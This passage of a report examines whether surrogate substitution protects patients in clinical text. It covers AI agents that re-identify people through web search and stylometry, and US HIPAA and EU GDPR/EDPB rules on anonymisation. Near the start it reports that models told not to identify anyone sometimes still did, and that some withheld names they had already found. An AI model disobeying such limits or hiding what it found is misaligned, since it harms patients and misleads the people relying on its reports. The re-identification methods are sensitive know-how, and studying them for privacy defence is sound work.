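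False details can also harm someone else. If a surrogate age, town and job happen to fit a real person, an attacker may attribute the patient's illness to that person. Wen and Li warn that misdirecting an attacker in this way shifts the harm to someone else rather than removing it. A label such as [TOWN-1] avoids this risk because it doesn't name a real town.

When the models were instructed not to identify anyone, average success fell to 21.6%, but Llama 4 Maverick identified more people than before. In 37% of the cases where a model withheld the name, it had already found that name during its search. A hospital can't rely on such instructions, because the attacker decides what to tell the model.

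### Writing style

Replacing names, dates and places with surrogates leaves a writer's sentence length, punctuation and favourite words almost unchanged. Stylometry compares such habits to identify an author. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent*, built an agent on GPT-4.1 that measures these features in news articles and prompts the model to judge whether two texts have the same author.

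In one test, the agent had one suspect and 500 of that person's earlier articles, and had to pick out the suspect's work from a set in which half the articles were by other people. Its F1 score was 0.827. The score fell to 0.595 with three suspects and 0.363 with ten.

When the agent started with no suspects, it ranked the true author first for 7.8% of articles, and it needed a prepared database of authors and their earlier work to do so. When it had to find candidates by web search alone, it never named the right author.

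Simple paraphrasing reduced the one-suspect score from 0.827 to 0.762, while rewriting the features that had revealed the author reduced it to 0.561, close to chance. Zhang and Zhang did not test surrogates, but replacing only a few words per page would probably do little to hide an author's style.

The style of a discharge letter points to the doctor rather than the patient, but it could still narrow the search for the patient, because a doctor's name leads to a hospital and a department. The risk is more direct when people write about themselves, as in a complaint to a bank. Rewriting a whole document to hide its style can also damage the content, as the lower scores on Hou and colleagues' rewritten passages suggest.

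### Famous companies and ordinary patients

Companies are probably the easiest to identify, since models have read so much about them. Wu and colleagues, citing Lopez-Lira and colleagues, report that models often work out the company and date of a masked text from its context. Greve and Sablica found that swapping real names between earnings calls hid identities little better than masking did. Most patients are unknown to a model, so it needs search or a second database to identify them.

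There is less evidence from hospital notes, partly because researchers rarely have permission to attack them. Lermen and colleagues describe work by Xin and colleagues, who examined medical records after commercial software had removed personal details. An attacker with auxiliary knowledge could still infer sensitive facts about people from the records. This is a lesser harm than naming a stranger. For example, a neighbour who already knows that a record is Keller's could learn other things about Keller from it.

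An audit at the University of California, San Francisco was more reassuring. The university has given its researchers more than 130 million de-identified notes about 2.75 million patients. US health privacy law lists 18 categories of identifiers, and Hellemans and colleagues report that outside auditors found none left in the 17 categories other than dates. The auditors estimated that shifted dates put fewer than 0.025% of patients, or about 690 people, at risk of re-identification. Such estimates depend on what the auditors assume an attacker knows, and attackers may be able to learn more by using agents that search the web.

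### What US law requires

Safe Harbor, one of two ways HIPAA lets hospitals treat notes as de-identified, requires a hospital to remove 18 listed types of detail and have no actual knowledge that someone could identify a patient from the rest. Realistic surrogates can meet the first condition as well as black bars do, because both remove the original details.

The last item on the list covers unique identifying characteristics, which might include being the only ferry captain in a small town, although occupation is not listed separately. Under the health department's guidance, a hospital doesn't have actual knowledge merely because it has read studies of re-identification. Results such as Wen and Li's therefore do not by themselves make a Safe Harbor release unlawful.

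Under *Expert Determination*, someone with statistical expertise must conclude that the risk of identification is very small. The expert must consider who will receive the notes and what other information is reasonably available to them, so an expert who approved a set of notes before web-searching agents existed might reach a different conclusion today.

### What EU law requires

Under the GDPR, data are anonymous only if nobody can identify the person by means "reasonably likely to be used". In *EDPS v SRB* (2025), the EU Court of Justice held that data with codes in place of names can be personal for one organisation and anonymous for another, depending on each one's means of identifying people. The case concerned coded comments from shareholders and creditors that the Single Resolution Board, an EU body that deals with failing banks, had sent to the consultancy Deloitte.

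The Board still lost on its duty to inform people. It argued that it did not have to name Deloitte as a recipient if Deloitte could not identify anyone. The Court judged identifiability from the Board's position when it collected the data, and at that point the Board knew who had written the comments. A hospital that plans to share surrogate text is therefore not excused from telling patients just because the recipient will see only false names.

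In July 2026 the board of European data protection authorities applied the judgment in the EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026). This is a draft, on which the EDPB invited comments until 30 October. It distinguishes between two kinds of recipient, with different consequences for surrogate text:

- **A company that works on the hospital's instructions.** The hospital's own knowledge decides the matter. If a model provider processes Keller's disguised letter for the hospital, and the hospital keeps the table that links Vogt to Keller, the letter is personal data for the provider too.
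- **An independent research institute.** The institute's own means of identification decide the matter, provided that it sets its own purposes and does not act for the hospital.

The draft rule for companies that process data on another organization's instructions may change. Inside Privacy's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* calls the rule striking, because the SRB case itself involved sharing data with such a company, a fact the Court could not take into account. Under the draft, disguising a prompt reduces what an outside model provider learns but doesn't exempt the hospital from the GDPR.

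The attack results matter for an independent recipient. The EDPB counts a web search as a possible means of identification. The Court allows an organisation to disregard a means if it is impossible or unlawful, or if it needs disproportionate time, cost and labour. An attack that costs $1 to $4 per person is hard to call disproportionate. LexBlog's *EDPB Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026) notes that the EDPB expects AI agents to make re-identification even quicker and cheaper.

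Possible attackers include friends, colleagues and neighbours, who may know a great deal about one patient even if they can't search a database. A contract that forbids re-identification, like the agreement that Stanford's researchers sign, can support technical protection, but under the draft it isn't equal to a legal ban. A hospital also can't assume that nobody would want to identify its patients.

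The risk of identification can be above zero, but it must be insignificant for every person in the collection. Otherwise, the hospital has to treat the whole collection as personal data unless it handles the risky records separately. A low average risk is therefore not enough. If surrogates protect 9,999 patients but the last one is the region's only retired female ferry captain, the hospital has to remove her letter or change it further.

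EU legislators have also considered changing the definition of personal data. The European Commission proposed a clause under which information would not be personal for an organisation that can't identify the person. It would not become personal merely because a later recipient could identify them, according to wording quoted by the National Law Review. The EDPB, however, considers the information personal if the organisation is reasonably likely to pass it to someone who can identify the person. By July 2026 the Council, which represents the member states, had reportedly dropped the clause from its version (LexBlog), and negotiations were still to come.

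Under the draft guidelines, anonymous text can become personal data again if better search tools or newly published information raise the risk of identification above an insignificant level. Whoever processes the text then has to comply with the GDPR. The EDPB therefore recommends repeating the assessment periodically. A hospital can do this for notes on its own secure platform and withdraw access if the risk has grown, but it can't recall notes it has published.
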